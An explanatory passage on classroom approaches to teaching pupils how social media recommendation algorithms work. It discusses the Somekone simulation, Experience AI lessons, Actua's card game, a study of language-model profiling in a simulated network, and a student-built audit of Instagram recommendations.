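Somekone's developers have tested it with roughly 400 children in dozens of schools. It is free to use in Finnish, English, German and French, but the teaching materials were only in Finnish when the Raspberry Pi Foundation reported on it. Teachers elsewhere would have the simulation without the accompanying discussions. In the Finnish team's teaching model, pupils first say how they think social media works, which lets the teacher find misconceptions before the simulation starts. Researchers who study conceptual change recommend this step because a teacher who doesn't know about a pupil's hashtag theory can't choose an example that contradicts it.

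The Foundation also offers a unit called *AI and Social Media (8-12)*, developed with the organisation Digital Moment. In the first of three lessons, students use a simulated feed and see how it responds to them. The other two cover how designers and posters try to hold people's attention. The unit is part of Experience AI, a free programme that the Foundation developed with Google DeepMind (Raspberry Pi Foundation, *Experience AI impact report*, 2026). Because Google owns YouTube, it has an interest in what students learn about feeds, and independent researchers would be better placed to evaluate the lessons.

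Other activities cover some of the same material and are easier to fit into a school day than two long workshops. In the card game from Actua's *Ethical Algorithms* (2026), a Canadian teaching resource, pupils act as the algorithm and sort users into clusters. The Czech organisation AI dětem has a 45-minute lesson for ages 13 to 18 on how platforms track behaviour and the different ways they recommend content. However, a class with only 45 minutes will have little time to state its old theories and test them.

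Simulations can also show people how much their own behaviour reveals. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026) created a simulated social network and used language models to profile its users. The profiles were highly accurate, even though many participants described themselves as protective of their data. Most expected to think more carefully about their online interactions. Khan's participants were more doubtful that they could change much. Both studies recorded only expectations, so neither can show whether those expectations were right.

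A few older students have gone beyond simulations. KInIT's *How Students Help (Us) Audit Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes a graduation project in which secondary school students, supervised by researchers, built a system to audit Instagram's recommendations on Android phones without access to the rules behind them. Few classes could attempt anything so technical, but pupils might predict how a new account's feed will change if it watches only one kind of video, and then check. A wrong prediction would give them a more direct reason to doubt their theory of a real feed than a simulation can.
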